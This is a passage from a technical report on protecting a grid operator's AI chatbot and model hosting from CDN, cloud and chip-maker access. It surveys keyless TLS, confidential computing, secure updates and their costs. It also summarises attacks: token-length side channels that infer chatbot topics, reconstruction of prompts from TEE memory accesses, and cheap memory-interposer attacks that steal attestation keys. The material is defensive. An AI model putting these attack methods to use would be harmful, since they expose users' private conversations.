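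The CDN company therefore learns more than the cloud company that runs the model, because it also receives the street address and the finished reply. Running the model at home would not change this, because steps 1 to 5 would stay the same.

Most websites let a CDN read their traffic because it has to do so to filter and cache it. *InviCloak* (Lin, Xin and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 measurement in which 76.5% of organisations shared their private keys with an outside hosting company. Of 100 of the most popular websites examined in the paper, 67 used another company's CDN, and 35 of the 67 sent users' passwords through it. Another 25 exposed the network addresses of their own login servers, which suggests they preferred to keep passwords away from the CDN.

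Model companies use CDNs too. If the CDN decrypts traffic, customers' prompts pass in plaintext through a company that their contracts may not mention. The grid operator should ask its model company about this before sending any hard questions.

### What a compelled or compromised CDN could do

A CDN company under a government order, or an intruder with control of its servers, could do the following:

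- Read and log questions, replies and visitors' network addresses, for everyone or for a few chosen people.
- Alter a page or its scripts, for instance so that the browser also sends each keystroke somewhere else. It could serve the altered version to one visitor only.
- Change an answer, such as the date of a planned power cut.
- Redirect visitors to an imitation of the site.
- Obtain further certificates for the address. Certificate authorities often check control of an address by asking the applicant to place a random code there, and the CDN can do that because it answers for the address.
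- Stop serving the site.

An outsider can sometimes read the data without controlling any of the infrastructure. In a web cache deception attack, the attacker tricks the CDN into storing a page with another user's personal details and then requests the stored copy.

The grid operator can look for altered pages by loading its own site from ordinary home connections and comparing the result with the original. This check would miss a change aimed at a single customer.

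### The remedies and their costs

The best-known remedy, keyless TLS, keeps the private key on a server in the customer's building. A connection needs this key only once, during setup. Cloudflare's *How does keyless SSL work?* (SSL is the older name for TLS) explains the usual variant. The CDN server sends the values for the new connection to the customer's key server, which signs them and returns the signature. The browser accepts the signature, then it and the CDN server calculate the session keys.

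With keyless TLS, the CDN company never gets the private key, but it holds the session keys that decrypt the conversation. Cloudflare's *Keyless SSL* states that the service requires the company to "decrypt, inspect, and re-encrypt traffic". Keyless TLS still prevents a thief from stealing the private key from the CDN company, and it lets the customer stop new connections by refusing to sign. It offers almost no protection against a disclosure order. It also makes the site dependent on the key server, and *Content Delivery over TLS*, a cryptographic analysis, warns that such designs may be open to subtle attacks.

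Customers can choose the country where Cloudflare or a partner stores their keys. If only servers in the chosen countries can decrypt, the keys stay out of data centres that a hostile local government could raid. The CDN company's own government can still order the company to use the servers it controls in those countries.

A more effective option is for the CDN to pass traffic through without decrypting it, so that the browser's encrypted connection ends at the gateway at home. The CDN can still absorb the flood of junk traffic in a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, but it cannot search messages for attacks or cache pages. It can still see network addresses, the size and timing of traffic, and usually the name of the site.

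Pass-through has a weakness in the certificate check, because a CDN on the path could still obtain its own certificate for the grid operator's address and start decrypting traffic. The operator can publish a DNS record that names the one certificate authority, and the one account there, that may issue certificates for its address. It can also watch the public logs in which authorities record new certificates. Both measures work best if a different company runs the DNS, because a CDN that also runs the DNS could change the record. Lin and colleagues found that 57% of the CDN users among 10,000 popular websites already kept their DNS separate from their CDN.

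*InviCloak* (Lin et al.) leaves the CDN in place and encrypts private messages a second time. The website publishes an additional public key through DNS. A script in the browser uses this key to agree on a secret with a proxy on the website operator's premises, and encrypts each private message inside the normal TLS connection. The CDN removes the TLS layer and forwards the still-encrypted message, while caching public pages as before. In laboratory tests with copies of 50 popular sites, the median page load time rose from 2.0 to 2.1 seconds.

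But the script itself arrives through the CDN. A CDN company that only reads traffic learns nothing from the private messages, but one that obeys an order to alter traffic could replace the script. To detect this, customers have to install a browser extension that checks the script against the key in DNS, and few will do that just to ask about a power cut. The design also assumes that nobody controls both the CDN and the DNS provider, but a government could give orders to both if they are in the same country.

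*Achieving Keyless CDNs with Conclaves* (Herwig, Garman and Levin) proposes running the CDN's software in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Lin and colleagues measured this design's throughput at about a third of normal. They calculate that the CDN company Akamai would have to add 580,000 servers to make up the difference, and that the processors alone would cost at least $116 million. A customer cannot count on a CDN company to spend that much.

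Finally, a website can serve its sensitive functions from a separate web address that does not use a CDN. Its own servers are then exposed directly to the internet, so it has to arrange its own protection against floods of traffic. The page where the customer types must also come from the website's own servers. Lin and colleagues found that 54 of the 67 CDN users delivered the basic file of their homepage through the CDN, which could therefore alter the login form or the link to it.

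| Remedy | What the CDN company can read | Attack filtering | Caching and speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless TLS | Everything | Unchanged | Caching unchanged; one extra trip to the key server for a new connection |
| Keys limited to chosen countries | Everything, on servers in those countries | Unchanged | Longer trips for visitors elsewhere |
| Pass-through | Network addresses, sizes, times, usually the site's name | Floods only | No caching; every connection goes all the way home |
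| Message encryption | Public pages; sizes and times of private messages | Floods and suspicious visitors, but not the content of private messages | Public pages still cached; about 0.1 seconds more per page |
| Sensitive functions without a CDN | Nothing from those functions | The home organisation has to provide it | No caching for those functions |

### What encrypted answers still reveal

Even when nobody on the way can decrypt a conversation, the size and timing of its packets can show what it is about. Most chatbots stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model produces it. TLS adds a roughly constant number of bytes to each message:

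encrypted size = original size + constant

An observer can subtract the constant to learn each token's length. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) recounts that Weiss and colleagues used such lengths in 2024 to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' responses and infer the topic of 53%.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained programs to recognise one topic, the legality of money laundering, among 11,716 unrelated questions. They tested 28 models from several companies. For 17 of them, the best program scored above 97%, where 100% means finding every conversation on the topic with no false alarms. The lowest score was 71%. They also estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, an observer could find a fifth of those conversations for the same 17 models without any false alarms.

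This estimate is probably too confident. Even if a program raised no false alarm in all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true error rate could still be about 3 in 11,716, by the usual statistical rule for a count of zero. For the grid operator's 200,000 daily requests that would mean up to

200,000 × 3 ÷ 11,716 ≈ 51 false alarms

a day. About 20 requests would concern the topic, and the observer would find four of them. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading themselves. But an intelligence agency that can check 55 conversations by other means would find even this result useful.

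OpenAI and xAI changed their services to address the problem in August 2025, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other companies declined to. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each message to disguise its length. For one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not a practical one with current methods. Sending tokens in groups of five removed most of the risk for most models they tested, though one OpenAI model still scored 94.8%. Inserting fake packets lowered that model's score from 98.1% to 93.3%, but typically doubles or triples the traffic.

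*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) is less reassuring about these fixes. It found complete defences in only one of seven common ways of building a chatbot, and its attack recovered on average about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. The attacker first has to use the same chatbot to collect example questions and the traffic they produce. Anybody can do that with a public chatbot, but outsiders can't use the grid operator's engineering assistant.

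Padding also gives agents weak protection, because their pattern of work remains visible. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded teams of AI agents doing ten kinds of task, such as fixing bugs or analysing contracts. A program identified the kind of task from the encrypted traffic about 85% of the time. When the researchers removed all size information, it was still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The agents all used one small model on a laboratory server, and the program chose from a known list of tasks, so an observer of real traffic would probably do worse.

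The grid operator controls the gateway that sends the answers, so it can choose how to disguise the traffic. If the model writes 50 tokens a second for each customer, the gateway can collect them and send one block of fixed size every second, so a 500-token answer arrives in ten blocks. The gateway pads the last block and adds empty ones until the total is a multiple of five, which hides the exact length. Customers wait a second for the first words. Two Google models in McDonald and Bar Or's test already sent about 55 tokens per message, and for these models an estimated less than 1% of alarms on a rare topic were correct.

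### Government websites and the November 2025 outage

Kumar, Carisimo and colleagues (2024), in *Of Choices and Control*, measured who delivers the websites of governments and state-owned companies in 61 countries. Outside companies delivered 62% of the roughly one million web addresses in the study. Cloudflare served 49 of the 61 governments, nearly twice as many as Microsoft or Amazon, though in some countries it may deliver only a few pages.

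Servers inside the country delivered 87% of the addresses, but organisations registered abroad were responsible for 23%. Only 13% came from servers abroad, so foreign-registered organisations must have run the domestic servers that delivered at least 10%. A rule requiring only that servers be inside the country would have approved all of these addresses.

Argentina relied on outside companies for 90% of its government content and neighbouring Uruguay for only 2%, so a government can evidently run a public website without a foreign CDN. However, traffic to a domestically hosted site can still cross foreign networks. Kumar's *The Digital Roads to Government Services* traced the routes to government sites in 58 countries. In Albania, 86% of the routes crossed foreign networks, and only a third of the government's sites supported encrypted connections. The operators of those networks could read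 traffic to the unencrypted sites without an order to any CDN.

A Cloudflare outage on 18 November 2025 showed the risk of relying on one CDN. A change to database permissions doubled the size of a file that Cloudflare's bot filter uses. The company sends a new version of this file to its whole network every few minutes, and the software crashed when the file exceeded its limit of 200 entries. Visitors to many customers' sites saw error pages from about 11:20 to 14:30 UTC, and full recovery took until 17:06. The outage affected services including X, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company owned by Cisco. A business with no Cloudflare contract could therefore lose access to its hosted model if the model's provider relied on Cloudflare.

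The failure also made it harder for customers to switch away from Cloudflare, because most could not log in to the dashboard where they change their settings. Cloudflare Access, which checks users before they reach a company's internal applications, rejected most new logins, although existing sessions continued. For companies that used Cloudflare for both their CDN and their zero-trust checks, the failure disrupted both at once.

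Some customers may have improvised ways to bypass the CDN during the outage. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask afterwards, such as who had approved emergency DNS changes and whether temporary services were still running. Bypassing the CDN also bypasses its attack filter, so the home organisation needs its own filter ready before an outage.

### The grid operator's chatbot

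The grid operator keeps its public pages and outage map on the foreign CDN, because anyone may read them and traffic jumps during a storm. It moves the chat page and customer login to a separate address, which it serves from its own building.

The chatbot loses little speed or capacity this way. Nearly every answer is different and private, so a CDN could not cache it anyway, and most customers live in the same country as the servers. If each of an answer's 500 tokens takes 200 bytes with its packaging, one answer is 100 kilobytes. Even if all requests in the busiest hour came from the chatbot, the answers would need only

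24,000 × 100,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 3,600 seconds ≈ 5.3 million bits per second.

An ordinary office connection can carry ten times as much traffic. The main difficulty is floods of junk traffic, which a domestic telecoms company discards before they reach the building. It can do this without decrypting anything. The gateway takes over checking messages for attacks, and the grid operator's staff now have to keep its filter rules up to date. The chatbot also gets its own internet line so that a flood doesn't cut off the engineers. The grid operator prepares a pass-through service at a CDN for floods too large for the telecoms company to handle.

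A domestic company runs the DNS, but the foreign CDN could still change the link on the public homepage to lead to an imitation of the chat page. The grid operator therefore prints the chat address on its bills, and the chatbot never asks for a password.

### Edge devices and the vendor's signature

An edge device in a substation sits in an unstaffed building, may lose its connection for days, and gets its software from one vendor. Its protection begins with secure boot, a chain of checks that runs whenever the device starts. Permanent code in the processor checks the signature on the first program, that program checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the AI software and the model file. If a signature is wrong, the device does not load that component. Someone who steals the device or breaks into the substation network therefore cannot easily install different software.

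Secure boot does not protect against a vendor that is ordered to alter an update, because the altered update would carry the vendor's valid signature. Automatic updates make such an order easy to carry out, since the vendor can reach thousands of devices overnight or target one customer's devices by serial number.

The grid operator cannot do without updates, since old flaws would then stay open. It puts itself between the vendor and the devices instead. The purchase contract requires devices that accept an update only if it carries the grid operator's signature as well as the vendor's. The company has to settle this before delivery, because the keys that a processor trusts are often impossible to change later. Updates then take the following path:

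1. A server at home downloads the update and checks the vendor's signature. The devices have no connection to the vendor.
2. The company calculates the file's hash and compares it with the hash that other grid operators received. A difference could mean that the vendor made a special version for one customer.
3. The update runs for two weeks on a spare device in an isolated network. Staff play it recordings of real faults and watch for missed warnings and unexpected connections.
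4. Two employees approve the update, and the company adds its own signature.
5. Three of the company's 300 substations receive it first, then 30, then the rest. Each device keeps its previous version and returns to it if the new one fails to start properly.

Cloudflare's outage shows why step 5 matters. A faulty file reached the company's whole network within minutes. A staged release would probably have stopped it at the first few machines.

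The delay leaves devices exposed when the update fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. If the vendor is Chinese, the ministry may also have learned of the flaw soon after its discovery, because of China's two-day reporting rule. The grid operator shortens the test to 48 hours in such cases. It can accept some delay because nobody can reach the devices directly from the internet.

Testing will not reliably find a hidden function that waits for a certain date or signal. The vendor's software also checks the second signature, so a device altered at the factory could skip that check. The grid operator therefore adds barriers that don't depend on the device. A firewall from another manufacturer blocks every connection except those to the control room and the update server. Sensor readings reach the device through a data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction. An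 attacker who controls the device therefore can't use that link to reach the equipment that opens and closes circuits.

A hostile update could still suppress warnings, so technicians feed a recorded fault into each device's input at irregular intervals and check that the control room receives the warning. The company also keeps its regular inspections, and the existing protection relays work independently of the AI.

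### Identity, data and lost connections

Each device has its own certificate from the grid operator and keeps the matching private key in a security chip designed never to release it. The control room accepts warnings only from devices with known certificates. If somebody steals a device, the company revokes its certificate, and the other devices keep working.

The edge devices get 90-day certificates and renew them every month, so a device can be offline for about two months before its certificate expires. The one-hour certificates that suit programs in the data centre would expire if a device lost its connection for an afternoon. A stolen key would also stay valid longer with a 90-day certificate, so the control room checks every connection against a list of revoked certificates.

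The devices run their model locally, which keeps most of the data in the substation. A camera that produces two million bits a second would otherwise send

2,000,000 ÷ 8 × 86,400 seconds = 21.6 gigabytes

a day, and reveal who enters the building and when. With local inference, the control room normally receives only short warnings and the few images that explain them. The price is a smaller and less accurate model than a data centre could run. The grid operator retrains it at home and sends the new model file through the same signing and testing steps as other updates, because a changed model can miss faults just as changed software can.

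Vendors usually also want telemetry, meaning automatic reports on errors and usage. These could reveal where the devices are, which software version they run and which equipment is failing, so the firewall blocks them. When the vendor needs information for a repair, an employee exports the relevant log, removes any locations and sends it manually.

Physical theft or tampering is a more likely threat to the device than a secret order. The device encrypts its disk with a key that the security chip releases only after the device starts up correctly, and it stores images for at most 14 days. The company disables unused ports and fits a switch that alerts the control room when someone opens the case. A skilled attacker with enough time might still extract the key from a stolen device, so the key gives access only to the channel for that device's warnings.

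When the connection fails, the device keeps analysing images and stores timestamped warnings. The contract forbids any licence check that would stop the software after a period without contact with the vendor. Each device normally signals the control room once a minute. After ten minutes without a signal, the control room marks the substation as unmonitored, and after a day it sends someone to inspect the equipment.

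## Running a model so that the operator cannot read the data

The grid operator's open-weight model still runs on the cloud company's GPUs and must process prompts in plaintext. Confidential computing places the model in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the protected part of a processor that Herwig and colleagues wanted to use for CDNs. The cloud company's administrators should then find only ciphertext in the machine's memory.

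A model running under homomorphic encryption would take days to write one answer, while a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) runs at close to normal speed. However, using a TEE means the home organisation has to trust the chip makers and everyone with physical access to the server.

### Starting a model inside a TEE

Recent server processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares the hardware with others. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs have offered a matching confidential mode since the H100. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) points out that the GPU cannot provide the protection alone because it depends on an Intel or AMD TEE in the same server.

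The grid operator would start its model as follows:

1. At home, staff build an image of the virtual machine, containing the operating system and the program that runs the model. They record the image's hash and encrypt the fine-tuned weights with a key that stays at home.
2. The cloud company starts the image. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the cloud company's software never receives. It also calculates a hash of the software it loads, called a measurement.
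3. The GPU starts in confidential mode and signs a report on its own firmware and settings. The virtual machine checks this report before it sends the GPU any data, and the two encrypt the link between them.
4. A verifier, which is a program in the grid operator's building, sends the virtual machine a random number. The processor signs a statement containing that number, the measurement, its firmware version and a public key that the virtual machine has just created. This statement is the attestation, and the random number shows that it is new.
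5. The verifier traces the signature back to the chip maker's root certificate. It compares the measurement with the hash from step 1, and refuses outdated firmware or a machine in debugging mode. It checks the GPU's report in the same way.
6. If everything matches, the key server at home encrypts the key for the weights with the public key from the attestation. Only this virtual machine can open it.
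7. The gateway opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine, and sends the prompts through it.

Under zero trust, the rented server is one more device that must pass a health check before it gets access. The check also helps protect against altered answers, because if the cloud company started a different program, the measurement would change and the server would not receive the weights.

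### What stays visible

The cloud company still knows who rents the machine, when it is busy, and how large each message is. It can also switch the machine off. Designs of this kind usually do not address that risk, and *PAL*M* (2026), a system that uses the same hardware to prove facts about a model, explicitly excludes denial of service.

Attestation identifies the software that started, but doesn't show that the software is harmless. If the software writes prompts to an unencrypted disk, the cloud company can read them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) notes that customers using Intel's TDX are responsible for encrypting the file system. The grid operator's image therefore encrypts its disk, keeps no prompt log and has no administrator login.

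Protection also depends on the GPU generation. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 does not encrypt its own memory, and the direct links between several H100s are unprotected. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both.

### Services that already use it

Google's Private AI Compute, introduced in November 2025, lets a phone send demanding AI tasks to Google's data centres. It runs language models on Google's own AI chips, which the company says have protection comparable to a typical TEE. Google also says that its servers run only attested programs, that administrators cannot access them, and that the servers verify one another before exchanging data. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing serve the same purpose.

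Users of these services did not write the software, so they have no hash to compare with the measurement. A public log can provide one. The company adds the hash of every release to a list that it cannot change without being noticed, and the phone connects only to servers whose measurement is on the list. A special version for one user would then have to appear in the log too. Somebody also has to inspect the code, because the hash does not show what the program does.

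Google paid the security firm NCC Group for such an inspection. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes an architecture review followed by detailed checks of selected components, including the encryption library, a relay that hides users' network addresses, and the log. The firm found three flaws in the attestation mechanism that could interrupt the service, and Google was working on fixes. NCC Group (2025) concluded that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposure to outsiders, "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". That exception covers obeying a government order, the case that matters here, because a company that obeys one acts as a whole organisation.

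These services are for phone users. An organisation with its own model would rent a confidential virtual machine with a GPU, which Microsoft and Google both offered by 2025. The hosted model that the grid operator uses for hard questions is harder to protect this way, because the model company will not hand over its weights or let customers build the image. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) mentions that Anthropic has developed software for loading models into confidential virtual machines. Until its own model company offers attestation with a public log, the grid operator has to assume that the service can read everything it receives.

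### What it costs

Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich rented a confidential and an ordinary virtual machine from Microsoft, each with one H100 GPU. They ran the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model, and varied the length of the prompts and the number processed at once. The confidential machine produced 4% to 8% fewer tokens per second, and the gap shrank as the load grew. The test covered only one small model on one GPU. The H100 does not encrypt its own memory, so the results exclude any slowdown that GPU memory encryption would cause.

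The same study ran models on Intel processors without any GPU. The TEE lowered throughput by less than 10% when the model fitted on one processor. With few simultaneous requests, a confidential GPU cost up to twice as much per token as the processor alone, but at 128 requests the costs were equal. A processor-only TEE could therefore suit a small model with few users, and would remove NVIDIA from the list of companies to trust. (Intel supplied hardware for the study.)

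Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, made a cleaner comparison by testing the same models with the protection on and off, using the same disks and a single computer with eight Blackwell B200 GPUs. A model with 229 billion parameters lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight. With stock software, however, a small model on a single GPU lost 34% to 39%.

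After each step, the software copies the new tokens from the GPU to the CPU. The GPU normally starts its next step during the copy, but in confidential mode the stock software made it wait for the copy to finish, which caused the large loss. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, and the loss on a single GPU fell below 1%.

Both work for Confidential.ai, a company that sells this technology, so they have an interest in low numbers. However, they published the bad results with the good ones and described the set-up in enough detail for others to repeat it. The headline figures are also for long answers of 2,048 tokens. With 512-token answers, close to the grid operator's average of 500, the eight-GPU machine lost 7.4% or 10.1%, depending on the length of the prompts. These were single runs and could be off by about two percentage points.

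Users may notice the delay more than the lost throughput. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that requests took about 21% longer with one model and 27% to 30% longer with another, so a ten-second answer would take about twelve or thirteen seconds.

The grid operator needs 3,333 tokens a second in its busiest hour, and we assumed 2,500 for each server. With 3% overhead, two servers produce

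2 × 2,500 × 0.97 = 4,850 tokens a second,

which is plenty. With 35% overhead they produce

2 × 2,500 × 0.65 = 3,250 tokens a second,

and the company needs a third. A spare makes that three servers in the first case and four in the second. At the more realistic 10%, two still suffice, with 4,500 tokens a second. The result depends on the assumed speed, since servers that wrote 2,600 tokens a second would manage in pairs even at 35%. The company should therefore test its own model with its own prompts before it signs a contract, and ask which version of the serving software the price assumes.

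### Inferring prompts from outside the TEE

An operator with ordinary control of the host software can sometimes work out what is happening inside a TEE without decrypting anything. The virtual machine shares the processor's caches with the host, and the host still manages the virtual machine's memory. The operator can therefore observe which parts of memory the virtual machine uses and draw conclusions about the data. This is called a side-channel attack.

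Hornetz and colleagues applied it to language models on Intel TDX. Before a model can read a prompt, a program on the processor looks up each piece of text in a table of tokens, and different words lead to different places in the table. From one recording of these lookups, they reconstructed prompts that were on average 91.5% similar to the originals for one model and 94.2% for another. They needed control over the host, which every cloud company already has, but no physical access.

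They also wrote a version of the lookup program whose memory accesses do not depend on the text, and report that the loss of speed is acceptable. Intel responds that software inside the TEE can prevent such attacks if developers follow its guidance (*TDXRay*, 2026). AMD places these techniques outside the threat model of SEV-SNP and also recommends careful programming (*TDXRay*, 2026), so both companies leave prevention to the customer.

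More simply, the grid operator's gateway can convert the text into token numbers locally and convert the numbers in the reply back into text. The lookup that revealed the prompts then never runs on the rented machine. This prevents only the known leak, and other steps may leak too.

### Attacks on the memory modules

A server's main memory sits on removable modules beside the processor. In 2025, two research groups published three attacks that use a small circuit board between a module and its slot to defeat the encryption of data passing between the processor and memory.

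In the Battering RAM attack, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, the board manipulates the signals so that the processor allows access to memory it should protect. KU Leuven puts the cost of the board below 50 euros. WireTap, an attack from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only reads the signals. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of equipment for the two attacks at $50 to $1,000. Both attacks worked on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory.

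The WireTap group then extended its method to DDR5, the current type of memory, in an attack called *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026). The group built its equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attacker also has to modify the host's operating system.

The weakness is that the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext, so an observer can learn to recognise values without the key. Intel's earlier TEE for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes. The server version protects up to a terabyte, which large AI models need. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update.

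*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that used only software to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Milan is an older generation, but many servers stay in use for years.

| Attack | Equipment | What it exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Circuit board under €50 | Protected memory on Intel and AMD servers |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Protected data and attestation keys on Intel servers |
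| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on fully updated Intel servers; signing keys inside an AMD virtual machine |
| EPYC Milan attack (2026) | None | The secret behind AMD's attestation keys |

A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen prompt, because whoever holds it can sign false statements about any machine. Chuang and colleagues used one to make an unprotected computer look like a genuine TEE. They could also present another computer's GPU report as their own, so AI programs passed NVIDIA's check while running unprotected.

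The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only weakly reassuring, because the KU Leuven team says its own attack leaves no trace.

### When the attacker may own the building

The chip makers do not dispute the findings. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In response to the earlier attacks, Intel (2025) declined to issue a CVE, the standard public identifier for a security flaw. It said an integrity check on newer processors gives extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to understand how well the platforms they trust are physically protected.

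The exclusion is reasonable for most customers. They fear hackers and dishonest employees, and a large cloud company has guards, cameras and locked cages. Chuang and colleagues summarise the makers' position as "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud".

A home organisation that fears an order to its cloud company wants a TEE because it can't rely on that company. It can't rely on the data centre's guards either, since they work for the same company. KU Leuven names data-centre maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible ways to reach the hardware. The operator controls the host's operating system and decides which server runs each customer's virtual machine, so it would need to prepare only one server for an attack and move the customer's virtual machine there.

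Sales literature can obscure the limits of a TEE's protection against physical attacks. *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare* (Amanna and Shinde, 2025), written by two Google Cloud employees, combines zero trust with confidential computing on Google Cloud. It describes data in a TEE as inaccessible even to physical hardware attacks, which contradicts Intel's and AMD's own statements.

A TEE is still worth using. Without it, an administrator can copy a customer's memory with a few commands. A TEE means that someone has to open a particular server, fit a device and alter the host software, or build a working side-channel attack. More people would know about it, and the operator could argue in court that the law on assistance does not require this much. This probably makes broad collection unattractive, but a well-funded agency interested in one country's power grid could decide it is worth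 the effort.

### Who vouches for the chips

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, describes trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a way to separate the party that runs a chip from the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. The chip maker is the party that secures the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so one government can give orders to the chip makers and to the grid operator's cloud company.

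The makers have several kinds of power over attestation:

- They hold the root keys behind every certificate. A maker could certify a key that is not locked inside a genuine processor, and the home verifier would accept its signature.
- They know secrets that ought to exist only in hardware. According to Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, the maker knows the attestation key or the secret it comes from. For one type of AMD key, AMD's own servers manage a secret for each cloud company.
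- They sign firmware. Intel signs the module that separates TDX virtual machines from the host. A verifier can notice a new version but not tell whether an order lies behind it. Outside reviews help, and Google notes that earlier examinations with Intel and Microsoft found several flaws in this module.
- They run verification services. The references in *EnclaveX* (2026), a design that joins processor and GPU TEEs, include two from NVIDIA, one for the status of its certificates and one for the correct measurements of its firmware. A service under orders could report a false result, or stop answering.

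No government is publicly known to have forced a chip maker to falsify an attestation. A firm that only sells processors is a poor fit for the definition of a provider in American surveillance law, though one that runs a verification service might fit better. A chip maker would also have a strong reason to resist, because a single proven forgery could ruin confidence in its products worldwide.

A forged certificate would not be enough on its own. The cloud company would also have to direct the customer's connection to the false machine, so two companies would have to obey and keep quiet. Cut-off orders face fewer obstacles, because export controls already allow the US government to stop the supply of chips and could plausibly cover firmware updates and verification services.

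The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, says the technology provides significant defence in depth but has known vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications. ANSSI considers it insufficient on its own to secure a whole system or to satisfy section 19.6 of SecNumCloud 3.2, the part of the French cloud standard that deals with foreign law. Version 3.2 added rules on a provider's legal form and shareholders, according to LSTI's *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*. A TEE cannot replace such rules, because it limits what an operator can easily read but does not affect who may give the operator orders.

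### Reducing the dependence

Some cloud services let an outside company check the attestation. NCC Group's *Public Report* on Confidential Space, a Google service for sensitive programs, calls Intel's Trust Authority an independent verifier. It is independent of Google, but Intel also makes the processor being checked, and both companies are subject to the same government. A verifier in the home organisation's own building is better because a false result from an outside service then no longer matters, although the home verifier still relies on the root keys. It can use the makers' published tools and keep its own copies of certificates and correct measurements.

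Public software logs work well against an order to change a service for one customer, since the altered version must either appear in the log or fail the check. They don't help if the attestation itself is false. The grid operator doesn't need a public log for its own image, because it knows the hash, but it does need one for firmware that the cloud company supplies. Many services fall short on this. ANSSI asks providers to allow attestation of everything the customer has to trust, not just the customer's own software.

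Controlling physical access addresses the memory attacks directly. Sakurai's method lets an organisation prove which machines it manages. The organisation reads each processor's unique number and issues a certificate for it, and the customer's verifier compares that number with the one in the attestation. The comparison added about five milliseconds in tests. It stops an attacker from using an attestation key stolen from a machine at home to impersonate a guarded data centre. Intel offers a similar scheme for its own processors.

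Sakurai assumes that attackers cannot reach the organisation's own machines. If the foreign cloud company issues the certificates, they prove only that the server is in a building owned by the company the customer is worried about. The method is more useful when somebody else guards the building. For example, the cloud company could place its servers in a domestic firm's data centre, where the firm inspects and seals each server, issues the certificate and accompanies every visitor. The TEE.fail attack needed both a device on the memory and a modified operating system. The domestic firm could fit the device and the cloud company could modify the operating system, but neither could do both alone.

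Mixing hardware from several makers is the least effective of these measures for keeping data secret. The memory system by Zhou and colleagues can run on TEEs from Intel, AMD, Amazon and Arm. They cite the CLOUD Act as one reason not to trust cloud companies. Their prototype, which ran mainly on AMD processors, lost less than 20% of its speed. An organisation with such software can stop using a maker whose chips turn out to be insecure. But each prompt is still in plaintext inside whichever machine handles it, so one compromised maker is enough to expose the data its chips process. A language model on a GPU depends on the security of products from two makers.

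Nationality limits the choice further, because Arm, in Britain, is the only one of the four companies based outside the United States. In September 2026, Sakurai could find no production hardware with Arm's new TEE and had to test on an emulator.

### The grid operator's servers

The grid operator decides to use confidential mode on its rented GPUs because this protection requires no additional servers. It chooses Blackwell GPUs for their encrypted links, and a site where a domestic firm controls access. The table shows how much access to the prompts various orders could then provide.

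| Order | What the recipients would have to do | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| To the cloud company, to copy memory | Read the virtual machine's memory from the host | Memory encryption |
| To the cloud company, to change the model program | Start a different image | The measurement changes, and the home key server withholds the key |
| To the cloud company, to watch the machine from outside | Reconstruct text from memory accesses | The gateway converts text to tokens at home, which closes the known route |
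| To the cloud company, to tamper with the server | Fit a device to the memory | The domestic firm's guards and seals |
| To a chip maker and the cloud company together | Certify a false machine and redirect the prompts to it | Nothing technical that the grid operator controls |

Because of the last row, the company keeps its existing rules on documents. Relay settings and security investigations still never leave the building, and the gateway still replaces names with placeholders. The new setup protects the passages that the company was already willing to send, which the cloud company could previously have read. The fine-tuned weights benefit most, because they used to be on the rented servers in plaintext constantly.

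The substation devices stay as they are, because they lack the large GPUs that offer a confidential mode and because they are in buildings that the grid operator controls.

Attestation also adds a way for the service to fail. After every restart, a server must pass the check again before it receives the key for the weights. If the verifier required a fresh response from NVIDIA's certificate service, an outage there or an order to cut off access could keep the model offline even though the hardware works. The grid operator's verifier therefore accepts a stored response for up to seven days. During that time it might accept a GPU whose certificate NVIDIA has just revoked, but the company takes this risk because NVIDIA could otherwise switch off the assistant.

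## Keeping the service running when a foreign supplier is ordered to stop

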